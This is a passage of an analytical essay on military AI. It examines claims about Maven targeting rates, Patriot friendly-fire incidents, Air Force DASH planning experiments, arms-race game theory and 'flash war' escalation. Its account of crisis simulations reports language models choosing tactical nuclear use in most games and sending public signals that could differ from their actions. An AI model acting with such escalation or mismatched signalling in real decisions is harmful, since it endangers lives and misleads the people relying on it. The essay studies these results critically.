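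The figures also don't measure accuracy. Manson told The Wire China that Maven's developers struggled to measure whether algorithms were better or worse than people, partly because they had no baseline for human performance. The NGA was hardly neutral, as it had been responsible for producing Maven's computer-vision models since 2022. The official may well have seen internal data that supports the figures, but outsiders have only that one person's summary.

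### The first day in Iran

US forces struck over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war that began on 28 February 2026, according to Central Command. The News' *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026) linked that total directly to Maven and Claude, relaying a Washington Post report that cited three people familiar with the system. CSIS calls the total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, which matches the ratio between the NGA official's first two numbers. Manson was more careful, telling Hendrix that the first-day figure "doesn't have to be because of AI".

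A different baseline gives a much smaller gain. RTÉ's *'Tech bros are going to war'* (2026) cites unnamed experts who estimated that the first day was roughly twice the scale of the "shock and awe" assault on Iraq in 2003. That would put the 2003 opening at about 500 targets, at least five times what the NGA official thought possible before Maven.

The two baselines may measure different things. The official could have meant targets that a force finds, checks and strikes on an ordinary day of war, while the opening of a campaign uses up a list that planners have been compiling for weeks or longer. If so, a prepared first day should be compared with another prepared first day. The increase is then about twofold, and Maven accounts for only part of it.

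| Case | Targets a day | Kind of figure | Origin |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Before Maven | under 100 | claimed capacity | NGA official, in Manson |
| With computer vision | 1,000 | claimed capacity | the same official |
| With language models as well | 5,000 | claimed capacity | the same official |
| Iraq, 2003 opening | about 500 | implied by "roughly twice" | unnamed experts, in RTÉ |
| Iran, first 24 hours | over 1,000 | targets struck | Central Command, in Hendrix |
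| Iran, after three weeks | 300–500 | targets struck | think-tank estimate, in Pigman |
| Iran, average over 38 days | about 342 | targets struck | White House total of 13,000, in Klare |

There is no public count of how many of the first thousand targets planners had prepared before the war. A substantial share may have been ready, since the "hundreds of targets" reported by the Post date from the planning stage. Some of the information was certainly old. According to a preliminary military assessment, US intelligence maps still failed to show that a school in Minab, hit that day, was no longer part of a military base.

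Sankar's comparison supports the idea that preparation mattered. He said in October that 50 people once needed two weeks to plan 1,000 strikes for a single day, and that one person can now do it in four hours. Assuming a 40-hour week, the work has fallen from 4,000 hours to four. This is a supplier's claim, made in a television interview, but if it is right, armed forces could strike 1,000 targets in a day without AI if they had two weeks' notice. The United States chose when this war would start, so its planners may have had that long. Maven would then have saved a great deal of staff work without adding much to the number of strikes on the first day.

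Four hours for 1,000 strikes is about 14 seconds each. Nobody can examine the evidence for a target in that time, so Sankar was presumably describing the assignment of aircraft and weapons to targets that people had already checked. The claim is alarming if he also meant the checking.

The supply of aircraft and munitions limits the pace of strikes, however good the target list is. Hitting 1,000 targets with two weapons each would take 2,000 weapons, all already within reach of Iran, and the United States was attacking jointly with Israel. If the United States had assembled twice the striking power it had in 2003, that could explain a doubling without any help from software. CSIS credits Maven with a tenfold gain but does not compare the total with the number of aircraft or missiles used. Stanley cites the 13,000 targets as AI "at scale" and does not make that comparison either.

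The later figures suggest that target lists did not limit the pace of the campaign. With language models installed, the system could supposedly support 5,000 targets a day, but US forces averaged about 342 and did not come near 5,000 even on the first day. They may have been short of aircraft, weapons or targets worth hitting. Stanley hinted at a weapons shortage when he asked in September whether American supply chains could sustain such a pace for months or years.

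The case for Maven is stronger in the weeks after the opening, when the prepared list was running down and staffs had to find new targets and check old ones. Keeping up 300 to 500 targets a day at that stage is harder to explain by advance planning alone. But the White House total includes 1,450 targets in Iran's industrial base, and planners could have listed factories in advance because they don't move.

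The Pentagon may already hold the data to settle much of this. Manson was told that every piece of data in such systems carries a tag that investigators can follow, so they should be able to find out when each target entered the list, who approved it and when a weapon hit it. Sorting the 13,000 targets by the date they were first entered would show how many were listed before the war. When Pigman asked about Maven's performance in Iran, the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment.

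## The speed argument: deciding before the opponent does

The speed argument concerns whether a force can act before the facts change, whereas the figures from Iran measured how many targets a force could handle in a day. Suppose a rocket-launcher crew drives into a field, fires and leaves, all within 20 minutes. An opponent will hit the launcher if it needs 15 minutes from detection to impact, but will hit an empty field if it needs an hour.

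The same thing can happen to whole armies. A commander might send the reserve north because of a report that was three hours old when the order went out. If the enemy makes a new decision every hour, its main force may already have turned south. The order was sensible when the staff began drafting it, but now the reserve is in the wrong place, and the next order has to start from there. In Boyd's theory of the loop, the faster side wins battles by keeping the slower side in this position.

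The Strategist's *AI in theatre* (2025), an article in a Microsoft-supported series, argues that AI can cut this cycle "from hours to seconds". It also concedes that speed alone does not guarantee an advantage, since an enemy can jam satellites, spoof sensors and tamper with data.

Deciding faster than the opponent helps only if the force has accurate information and can act at once. A force that fires within two minutes at anything resembling a launcher will waste missiles on wooden decoys, and an enemy who notices this will build more of them. If the nearest aircraft is 40 minutes away, deciding in ten seconds mostly means a longer wait for the aircraft to arrive.

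For speed to help, the opponent's choices must also depend on timing. Speed matters more against a launcher crew, which has to leave before the missile arrives, than against a bridge, which can't move. An enemy in deep bunkers who intends to hold out for a year loses little when the other side's planning cycle shrinks from a day to an hour. Even against a moving target, extra speed stops helping once the attack arrives in time. Hitting the launcher after five minutes instead of 15 helps only if it would have fired in between.

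### Seconds or hours

In some tasks, the speed of the attack limits how long a person has to decide. A small drone flying at 50 metres a second, first seen two kilometres away, arrives in 40 seconds. One operator facing 20 of them at once would have two seconds for each. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the US Army's Patriot air-defence system for more than 35 years, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that engaging ballistic missiles is too complex and too quick for a person to take part directly, and that a large salvo could overwhelm operators who tried.

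Cyber defence can require equally fast decisions, because malicious software can spread between computers in seconds. But mistakes are often easier to undo. If a program wrongly disconnects an office computer, a technician can reconnect it the same afternoon, whereas nobody can reverse an interceptor strike on the wrong aircraft. The case for automatic action is therefore stronger in cyber defence, except when the computer runs a critical system, such as a radar that is tracking a missile.

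Other tasks allow hours or days. Staff planning an attack on a bridge can usually wait for another satellite pass, and a campaign plan may take weeks. Faster software is still useful for this work. Scale AI's marketing piece *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster* claims that the company's AI agents cut planning time by 36%. If the claim holds, a 72-hour planning process would take about 46 hours. The staff could use the 26 hours saved to strike sooner, start later with fresher information, or check whether anyone lives beside the bridge. The task doesn't require them to strike sooner, so ministries weaken their case when they use missile defence to justify shorter human steps in this kind of planning too.

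### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Even where seconds count, errors can do serious harm. Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which it holds fire until an operator authorises the launch, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged eight of the engagements successful and the ninth probably so. None of the missiles caused damage or loss of life to coalition forces, but Patriot units also shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen.

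On 22 March a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The computer's criteria were very broad because its programmers had based them on missiles from all over the world instead of those Iraq was known to have. The Patriot crew's equipment queried the aircraft's identity electronically and got no answer, probably because the Tornado's transponder had lost power. The crew had not loaded the codes for a second identification method. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could see little of the air traffic around them.

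The crew had about a minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they fired on the Tornado, killing both men aboard. They believed it was a missile coming for them, so waiting would have seemed suicidal. But waiting would probably have been the right decision, because according to the inquiry, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

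Commanders responded by keeping the launchers on standby while the rest of the system stayed in automatic mode, so that someone could check again before anything fired. On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, which Hawley attributes to electromagnetic interference. The officer in charge at the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare, but in automatic mode a launcher fires once it is ready. The interceptor's search for the missile led it to a US Navy F/A-18, which it destroyed, killing the pilot.

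US Central Command gave a different account, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). It said that two batteries and a command centre each mistook the jet for a missile, that their matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident", and that the centre ordered the launch. The two accounts differ on whether anybody meant to fire, but in both the second look failed. If Central Command is right, the agreement between the batteries made things worse, because both had made the same mistake.

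The numbers resemble those for object detectors. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot had to stop only nine missiles. Two fatal errors in 41,000 flights is a tiny rate, but those two friendly aircraft made up 18 per cent of the eleven targets that Patriot engaged. The Defense Science Board concluded that the largely automatic procedure would suit a heavy missile attack but was poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft.

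The Board recommended more operator control. The Air Force had already gone further, forbidding Patriot units to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley observes that a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to get permission, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, no more missiles came. He blames poor training and unquestioning trust more than automation itself, and he still considers near-autonomous operation necessary against a mass attack.

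Much of what could have saved the Tornado had to be done before the battery crew's minute to decide began. Engineers could have narrowed the criteria for identifying missiles to Iraqi weapons, planners could have routed aircraft away from the batteries, and technicians could have fitted a warning of transponder failure. None of these measures would have slowed the defence against real missiles.

### What a tenfold gain is worth

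Some tasks, such as hitting a launcher in the field, have deadlines of minutes, which puts them between missile defence and campaign planning. Suppose the kill chain for such a target takes 60 minutes, with 30 spent on analysis and decision and 30 on moving a drone into position, passing on the order and flying a weapon to the target. Software that makes analysis and decision ten times faster cuts them to three minutes. The whole chain then takes 33 minutes, making it 1.8 times as fast.

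Computer engineers know this limit as Amdahl's law. If a fraction *p* of the total time becomes *s* times faster, the whole process becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. With *p* at one half, even instantaneous software could only double the speed. The result depends heavily on how much of the hour the software can affect:

| Analysis and decision, out of 60 minutes | Total after a tenfold speed-up | Overall gain | Gain if they took no time at all |
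|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 minutes | 51 minutes | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |
| 30 minutes | 33 minutes | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 50 minutes | 15 minutes | 4 times | 6 times |

A gain of 1.8 times can still be decisive. If the launcher stays for 40 minutes, shortening the chain from 60 minutes to 33 makes it possible to hit the launcher before it leaves. If it leaves after 20 minutes, no software will help, because the remaining steps take 30. A ministry in that position would do better to buy artillery it can place closer to the target.

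### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force has run the most detailed public tests of whether AI speeds up military decisions. Its Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, bring military crews and software companies together in Las Vegas for about two weeks. After the first sprint, in 2025, the Air Force said that AI had made planning seven times faster without adding mistakes.

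That summer, DASH-2 covered one narrow task, choosing the best available weapon for a target that someone had already identified. Six company teams and one military team watched crews do the work by hand, then built tools to help. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) quotes Major General Robert Claude on the results. People produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, and the AI produced ten in roughly eight seconds. People therefore took about 320 seconds per option and the AI about 0.8, a roughly 400-fold difference.

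But not all of the machine's options were viable. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gave the example of a weapon with an infrared sensor that the software proposed for use in cloudy weather. An officer could easily miss that error, since the aircraft, weapon and target all look right and only the weather makes the option unworkable. Claude blamed such errors on the two-week schedule and expected developers to fix them, but said a person would have to check the options for the foreseeable future.

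The official account was more favourable. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software was about as accurate as people, and that in one case a single adjustment to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to over 90. Both accounts can be true if the crews also made many mistakes, as the next experiment suggests they did.

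In DASH-3, in autumn 2025, American, Canadian and British operators had to build fuller plans for tasks such as moving aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a drifting Navy ship. People took about 19 minutes, and evaluators judged 48 per cent of their options viable and tactically valid, compared with 97 per cent for the best AI tool. According to Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an Air Force news release, the tools worked in under a minute and were "up to 90% faster". These two figures don't quite fit, because cutting 19 minutes by 90 per cent leaves nearly two minutes. The release may combine results from different tools or problems.

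Only one of the six tools that companies supplied scored 97 per cent, and the Air Force has not published comparable scores for the others. Picking out the best tool after the test overstates its performance. If all six tools had a true rate of 85 per cent and evaluators scored 30 options from each, luck alone would lift the best score to about 93 per cent. Luck could not explain the gap between 97 and 48 per cent, but a fairer comparison would set the best tool against the best crew, or the average tool against the average crew.

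The human score needs as much care. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work, says in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* that the organisers deliberately took operators outside their normal training. Most knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships, space and electronic warfare. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The crews had an hour and about 20 pages of unfamiliar briefing material, and the organisers wanted them under stress. A planning staff whose options failed half the time in its ordinary work would soon be replaced, so the 48 per cent probably reflects this scenario more than the ability of military planners in general.

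The software received the same briefing, and Ohlund plausibly attributes its success to retaining details that people forgot under pressure. But the winning company had first cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its program could use. In a war, someone would have to repeat that work whenever the guidance changed, and the published times do not include it.

The Air Force also scored the results itself. It had a reason to want the programme to succeed, though it knows better than most outsiders whether a plan would work. Independent scorers who did not know which plans came from people would have made the 97 per cent figure more convincing.

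Weather is the most worrying omission. It had caused the error Claude described in DASH-2, but the DASH-3 simulation did not fully include it, and organisers announced effects such as airfield closures manually. A score of 97 per cent under those conditions does not show that the software had learned to keep infrared weapons away from clouds.

Even so, a tool that keeps track of every missile's range and every tanker's fuel would help a tired crew. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who began as a sceptic, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. But Ohlund himself said that none of the six tools was ready for operational use. Producing courses of action is just one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for developing an executable plan. If the steps took equal time, making this one instantaneous would shorten the process by less than 8 per cent.

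The experiments timed AI against people working by hand. Their published results support the claim that software can write good options quickly, which is an early step in the argument that the faster side wins. They do not show whether an opponent with its own plans and decoys would have fallen behind.

### Checking six thousand options

Two companies in DASH-2 each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If an officer spent 30 seconds on each solution, reviewing one company's output would take about 50 hours, so the Air Force would need about 50 officers working without a break to keep up with the software.

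The software could rank the options and show only the best three for each problem, which one officer could check in half an hour. But the ranking would then discard 99 per cent of the options before a person saw them. Showing three is also less of a safeguard than it seems, because a program that ignores clouds, for example, may make the same mistake in all three. If 70 per cent of options were valid and their faults were unrelated, all three would be bad less than 3 per cent of the time, but shared faults would make this more likely.

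Checking the machine's options reduces its 400-fold advantage but does not eliminate it. Generating ten options in eight seconds and reviewing each for 30 seconds takes just over five minutes, about a third of the crew's 16. If the errors are subtle enough that each review takes more than 95 seconds, the machine's ten options take longer than the crew's three. The subtle errors the general warned about therefore affect the speed claim as well as the accuracy claim.

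Errors can also build up when one tool feeds another. In May 2026 an Air Force experiment called MASH joined three software functions, which identified what could be done about a target, matched weapons to it and built a plan around them. Suppose three such tools were each right 97 per cent of the time, their errors were unrelated and nobody corrected anything in between. About 91 per cent of the plans would then have no errors. If each tool were right 70 per cent of the time, only 34 per cent would. Across all 13 steps, even 97 per cent accuracy at each step would leave about a third of plans with an error. A good score on one step is therefore weak evidence for automating the whole sequence.

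Newer results are limited so far. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) quotes Ohlund as saying that analysis of the MASH data was still under way, though early trends matched the previous gains in speed. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) describes a further sprint that collected data on operators' workload, but does not report how many plans were viable.

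### Cheap prediction, costly judgement

The best-known scholarly objection to replacing people with faster machines comes from economics. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action, which correspond roughly to Boyd's four steps. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a blurred shape is a launcher. Judgement means deciding how much each possible outcome matters. Machine learning makes prediction cheaper, and when a good becomes cheaper, whatever people use with it becomes more valuable, just as cheaper bread raises demand for butter. On this view, armed forces that buy a lot of prediction will also need more judgement.

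Suppose software gives an 80 per cent chance that a convoy is carrying shells and a 20 per cent chance that it is carrying families. A commander who considers killing the families three times as bad as letting the shells through should attack, because the expected harm of attacking (0.2 × 3 = 0.6) is less than that of waiting (0.8 × 1 = 0.8). A commander who considers it ten times as bad should wait, because the expected harm of attacking is then 2 (0.2 × 10). Getting the estimate in one second instead of ten minutes does not settle which commander is right.

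Goldfarb and Lindsay accept automation for some tasks. They expect machines to take over where data is plentiful and people can define the goal in advance, as in logistics. Intelligence and planning often have plenty of data but require difficult judgements, so people and machines should share the work. Strategy combines poor data with difficult judgements, so it is better left to people. They see the most danger where the goal is clear but the data is poor, because a machine will then pursue the goal efficiently against the wrong target. Patriot fits that description well. Everyone agreed that it should shoot down incoming missiles, but it shot down a Tornado aircraft.

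They also expect opponents to adapt. If AI becomes good at solving a particular problem, "a savvy adversary will attempt to change the problem", perhaps by poisoning the data, spreading disinformation or attacking the political will behind the war. Wars might then last longer and be less decisive, even though each strike took less time to plan. This is the most serious challenge to the speed argument, because quick decisions may win the kinds of engagement that the enemy soon starts to avoid. However, it is a forecast that the experiments in Las Vegas could hardly test.

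The economic argument has limits. More accurate prediction can make some judgements easier. If the software could truthfully report a 99.9 per cent chance of shells, both commanders would attack. And even if judgement becomes more valuable, people may not have time to exercise it during the event. With a missile 30 seconds away, they have to exercise it beforehand, when they write the rules. Goldfarb and Lindsay allow for this, noting that one judgement made in advance can govern many cases if people can specify the conditions precisely. The Patriot programmers tried to specify the conditions in advance but got them wrong.

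The view of AI as prediction predates language models that draft whole plans. When a DASH tool trades fuel against risk, it applies weights that somebody chose, as Maven does when it ranks strike options. A developer may have set the DASH tool's weights within the previous two weeks, and the commander may not know what they are.

Advocates of faster command accept more of this than their slogans suggest. The Strategist says that ultimate authority must remain human and describes AI as a way to help commanders think. Ohlund argues for generating many options, even though a force will carry out only some of them, because the rest keep alternatives open as the situation changes. Captain Dennis Williams, a Canadian participant in DASH-3, said that AI would free time for "the human aspects of warfare". This is a good reply, because a commander with 20 minutes to act, whose staff need 19 to write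 a plan, has only one minute to think about it. If software writes the plan in one minute, the commander has 19 minutes to think.

Whether commanders would get that time is less certain. In Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, a captain who took part in MASH says that one tasking used to take the team 50 minutes to an hour, and that with the tool they completed five or six in the same period. The team had also practiced for a week, which may account for some of the improvement. They used the time saved to handle more taskings, at ten or twelve minutes each, instead of thinking longer about each one. In a battle that could well be the right choice, since a neglected request may come from troops under fire.

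Someone with the authority to act also has to choose among the extra plans. Ohlund explained that an air battle manager has no authority to order an attack in space or cyberspace and can only prepare the options for a general. A general who used to receive one set of options an hour would now receive five or six and have the same hour to choose.

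## The rivalry argument: adopting AI because adversaries will

According to the rivalry argument, it would be unsafe for a general whose software produces more options than anyone can read to slow it down, because an adversary may not do the same. Suppose one side's officers take two minutes to approve each strike, while the other side lets software approve strikes in two seconds. If the two forces find each other at the same moment, the one that relies on software fires first. The more careful side could lose without its restraint having protected anyone.

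This reasoning depends on the claims that the rival will remove the human step and that its software will work well enough for the change to help. Governments usually support the first claim by quoting the rival.

### Each side as the other's evidence

In 2017 Russian president Vladimir Putin said that whoever leads in AI "will be the ruler of the world". A year later, the Pentagon warned in its AI strategy that other states' investments "threaten to erode our technological and operational advantages". An essay from SIPRI cites both statements and adds that the sense of threat has grown since.

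McFaul and Bresnick report in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that many Chinese strategists also expect the force that better adopts military AI to have the advantage in future wars. American analysts then treat China's purchases as a reason to buy faster. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, concluded that China's rapid prototyping "should further motivate U.S. leaders to support defense acquisition reform". Chinese planners can now cite the Pentagon's "speed wins" order to argue for faster buying in China.

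This can happen without anyone lying. Both sides announce their ambitions but keep most of their test results secret, so each knows more about the other's goals than about its capabilities. Some of the people who encourage the race also profit from it. Goussac and Boulanin list industry advocacy, strategic competition and the lessons of recent wars among the pressures to buy faster.

*Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power* (Annett, 2026), an essay from the US National Defense University, argues that acting at AI tempo brings more advantage than "the more lethargic pace of norm development". Part of that advantage comes from leaving less opportunity for political intervention. But political leaders are the people who could stop a crisis, so limiting their opportunity to intervene also makes a crisis harder to stop. Annett accepts that faster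 combat doesn't reduce the risk of escalation or people's responsibility for it, and proposes moving authority back and forth between people and machines as tempo and risk change.

### What China's armed forces ask for

Chinese leaders describe the modernisation of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) as a move from mechanised forces to "informatised" ones, built on networks and data, and then to "intelligentised" ones, which use AI to analyse the data. The PLA's core operational concept, multi-domain precision warfare, calls for using AI to help find and strike weak points in an opponent's network of sensors, headquarters and weapons. Probasco and colleagues take part of their account of the doctrine from the Pentagon, which has a stake in how threatening that doctrine sounds.

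The rivalry argument assumes that adversaries will adopt military AI, and at least one Chinese officer has predicted this. In 2016 Chen Hanghui, of the PLA's Army Command College, wrote that combat would become too fast for the human brain and that commanders would have to cede most decisions to machines. Elsa Kania translated the passage in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017). One officer's article is not policy, and other Chinese writers are less confident. Sam Bresnick reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) and found defence experts worried that technical problems would keep the PLA from benefiting from AI.

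Purchasing records are better evidence than articles because they show what units will pay for. Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. One was for a system to coordinate reconnaissance and supporting fire with "low response latency". Another was for a way to control more than 80 airborne assets at once, over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for software to predict events from news reports and social media.

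Most of the requests involved small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments. The researchers found none for a major weapons system. Their definition of "AI-related" also covers virtual reality and smart manufacturing, so the total is not a count of weapons or command systems. The total also excludes classified purchases. The documents have since gone offline and the researchers do not cite them individually, so the translations are hard for outsiders to check.

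An earlier study by CSET, the Georgetown centre where all three researchers work, identified 343 AI-related equipment contracts in a sample of more than 66,000 procurement records from 2020, or about half of one per cent. The difference between 343 and the newer figure of 9,000 is not a reliable measure of growth, because the newer figure counts requests rather than equipment contracts, chosen by different methods and over a period twice as long.

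More recent requests name particular models. In August 2025 a PLA unit asked for a system using DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, for translation, flight-path analysis and image comparison. Another request was for a command system that would use DeepSeek with a group of uncrewed vehicles. McFaul and Bresnick conclude that the PLA is moving quickly, but concede that public records cannot support comprehensive claims about adoption.

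In the best-known Chinese claim about planning speed, researchers at Xi'an Technological University said in 2025 that their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, which would take human planners 48 hours. But 48 hours for 10,000 scenarios is about 17 seconds each, and no staff could properly assess a battlefield in that time. The human figure is probably nominal, and the claim doesn't establish whether the system's assessments were any good.

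Little is known about what AI the PLA has fielded. In a review carried by BusinessWorld, Reuters examined hundreds of Chinese papers, patents and procurement records but could not establish whether all the products had been built. The Decoder, summarising an article by American researchers, writes that Chinese officers and soldiers already use AI to simulate battlefields and model enemy behaviour. These are training and planning uses, far short of letting software approve strikes.

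China also has its own reasons to buy decision-support systems. According to Probasco and colleagues, the PLA hopes they will make up for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps. American restraint would not remove that motive, which supports one part of the rivalry argument. But leaders who distrust their officers may want software that gives headquarters more control, and they could be just as reluctant to trust a weapon that acts alone. The records are good evidence that China wants machines to advise its commanders, but they offer little support for the claim that it plans to let machines act without commanders' approval.

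### Fast or careful: a two-player table

Suppose two countries each choose between adopting military AI fast, with few human checks, and adopting it carefully, with the checks kept. In this invented scoring, if only one country goes fast, it gains 4 points and the other loses 8, because the other can't quickly replace lost ships. Each country that goes fast also loses 1 point to errors, such as shooting down friendly aircraft. If both go fast, neither gets ahead, and each loses another point to the risk of escalation.

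| First country, then rival | Rival careful | Rival fast |
|---|---:|---:|
| **First country careful** | 0, 0 | −8, 3 |
| **First country fast** | 3, −8 | −2, −2 |

A country that adopts military AI fast gets 3 points instead of 0 if its rival is careful, and −2 instead of −8 if its rival is also fast. Fast adoption is therefore the best choice whatever the rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both end up with −2, though both would have had 0 if they had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It is the situation most favourable to the rivalry argument, and even here both countries would gain from a limit that each could trust the other to keep.

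Higher costs of error or escalation change the answer. Careful adoption still yields 0 against a careful rival and −8 against a fast one:

| Case | Error cost | Escalation cost | Fast against careful | Fast against fast | Best choice |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Starting case | 1 | 1 | 3 | −2 | Fast, whatever the rival does |
| Costly escalation | 1 | 9 | 3 | −10 | The opposite of the rival's |
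| Costly errors | 5 | 1 | −1 | −6 | The same as the rival's |
| Very costly errors | 9 | 1 | −5 | −10 | Careful, whatever the rival does |

When escalation would be damaging, each country wants to be the only one with fast military AI. Both therefore have a reason to commit early and publicly to adopting it, hoping the other will back down. If neither does, the worst outcome follows.

When errors do serious harm, the better choice depends on how likely the rival is to go fast. If *p* is that probability, fast adoption is worth −1 − 5*p* on average and careful adoption −8*p*, so going fast is better once *p* is above one third. Even a government that would prefer both sides to be careful should therefore go fast if it thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the rival will. If that estimate is too high because its analysts mistook a university's press claim for a fielded system, the government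 may start a race that neither country wanted.

Which row applies depends on the task. A ship's missile defence may belong in the starting case, since the ship could be lost while someone deliberates. With automatic retaliation to a warning of nuclear attack, errors and escalation would both be very harmful, so caution would clearly be the better choice. The 8-point loss also assumes that the rival's software works, and a rival gains much less if the system it rushes into service attacks wooden decoys.

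The table also leaves out a third choice, buying quickly while keeping the human check, and it treats the decision as final. If the countries choose again every year, each can stay careful for as long as it sees the other doing so. But this is hard to see, because the same machine can wait for an operator's approval or proceed without it, as Anduril's Altius drone illustrated, and satellite images don't show how its software is set.

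### How two fast systems could start a war

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on autonomous weapons policy, calls the escalation risk a "flash war" in *Army of None* (2018). The name comes from the stock market's "flash crash". On 6 May 2010, US share indices that were already down about 4 per cent fell another 5 or 6 per cent within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. In one 14-second period, trading programs passed more than 27,000 futures contracts among themselves while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. The exchange's software then paused trading in those contracts for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

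In a war, no one can halt both sides' systems the way a stock exchange can halt trading. Suppose two navies are patrolling the same strait, and the first navy's drone boat loses its satellite signal and drifts towards the second navy's fleet. The second navy's software starts jamming the boat. The first navy's software treats jamming as a likely prelude to attack and switches on its targeting radars. The second navy's software detects the radars and fires at the boat, and the first navy's software fires back at the launcher, which is on a ship with 200 people aboard. If each step takes five seconds, all four are over in 20 seconds, before an officer who needs a minute to understand the first alert can intervene.

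Every rule in this example might have passed its own navy's tests. The danger comes from how the rules interact, which neither navy can test because each keeps its software secret.

Uncrewed systems can also calm a crisis. When Iran shot down a US surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that 150 deaths would have been disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He might have decided differently if a pilot had died. But the outcome also depended on Trump having time to reconsider, which the two navies' software would not have allowed.

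One remedy is for a force to build in its own pauses, such as letting software shoot at incoming missiles but requiring a person to approve any shot at a crewed ship. An enemy who learned of the rule might exploit it, for instance by firing from behind a crewed vessel. A pause could be too dangerous in missile defence, but waiting a minute before retaliating against a launcher would often do little harm.

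### Crisis simulations

No one has seen a real flash war, so the evidence about them comes from games. Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, ran a wargame for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) in which the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation the players had not intended. It was a single game, and the expert players had to guess how future machines would behave.

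In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, had language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games over 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's move, and then chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. The actions ranged from surrender to full nuclear war, and random accidents sometimes made an action more severe than the one the model had chosen.

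At least one model used a tactical nuclear weapon in 20 of the 21 games. All-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model gave in to its opponent, though some reduced their level of violence. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but became much more aggressive when there was a deadline. The deadline effect is the result most relevant to machine speed, because shorter decision times mean more deadlines.

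The result in 20 of the 21 games is striking, but all the games used one researcher's rules, so they are not 20 independent pieces of evidence. The models may also have treated the crisis as fiction, where a nuclear weapon introduced early tends to be used later. The sides took turns, so the experiment tested the models' judgement but not what happens when they act within seconds. Newer models may behave differently.

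All the players were models, so the games can't show whether people would have done better. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. People and models often agreed, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario significantly affected the models' choices. Those models are now several generations old. Together the experiments give a ministry good reason to test any model it wants to consult in a crisis, but they don't measure the probability of war.

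### Deterrence and the lesson of Ukraine

Supporters of fast adoption can reply that a slow response can also cause wars. An attacker may be tempted to strike if it believes it can destroy a defender's radars and launchers before the defender decides to respond. Automatic defences reduce that temptation, so a country that refused to build them might make an attack more likely.

The rivalry argument is a good one for fast defence but a weaker one for fast attack, because a country can also deter by ensuring that enough of its forces would survive. A submarine that nobody can find is still a threat the day after a surprise attack, so its government has time to think. If both sides instead rely on striking quickly, each has more reason to fear waiting, whereas deterrence should reduce that fear.

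The war in Ukraine is a good test of whether speed brings a lasting lead. Ukrainian forces used drones and Delta, a battlefield information system, against a larger opponent, and they had to keep changing both. Particular advantages often lasted only months. Russian jamming cut the hit rate of Excalibur, an American satellite-guided shell, to below 10 per cent, according to Ukrainian assessments that The Washington Post reported in 2024. Russia later used drones guided through fibre-optic cable, which jammers can't block, and Ukraine produced its own.

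Ukraine's experience supports quick updates, since a force that can't adapt at this pace will suffer. It gives much less support to removing human approval, because people piloted most of the drones. The war also provides no evidence of how likely a flash war is, because Russia and Ukraine were already fighting, whereas the United States and China would be trying to keep a collision at sea from becoming a war.

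### What Trump and Xi agreed about human control

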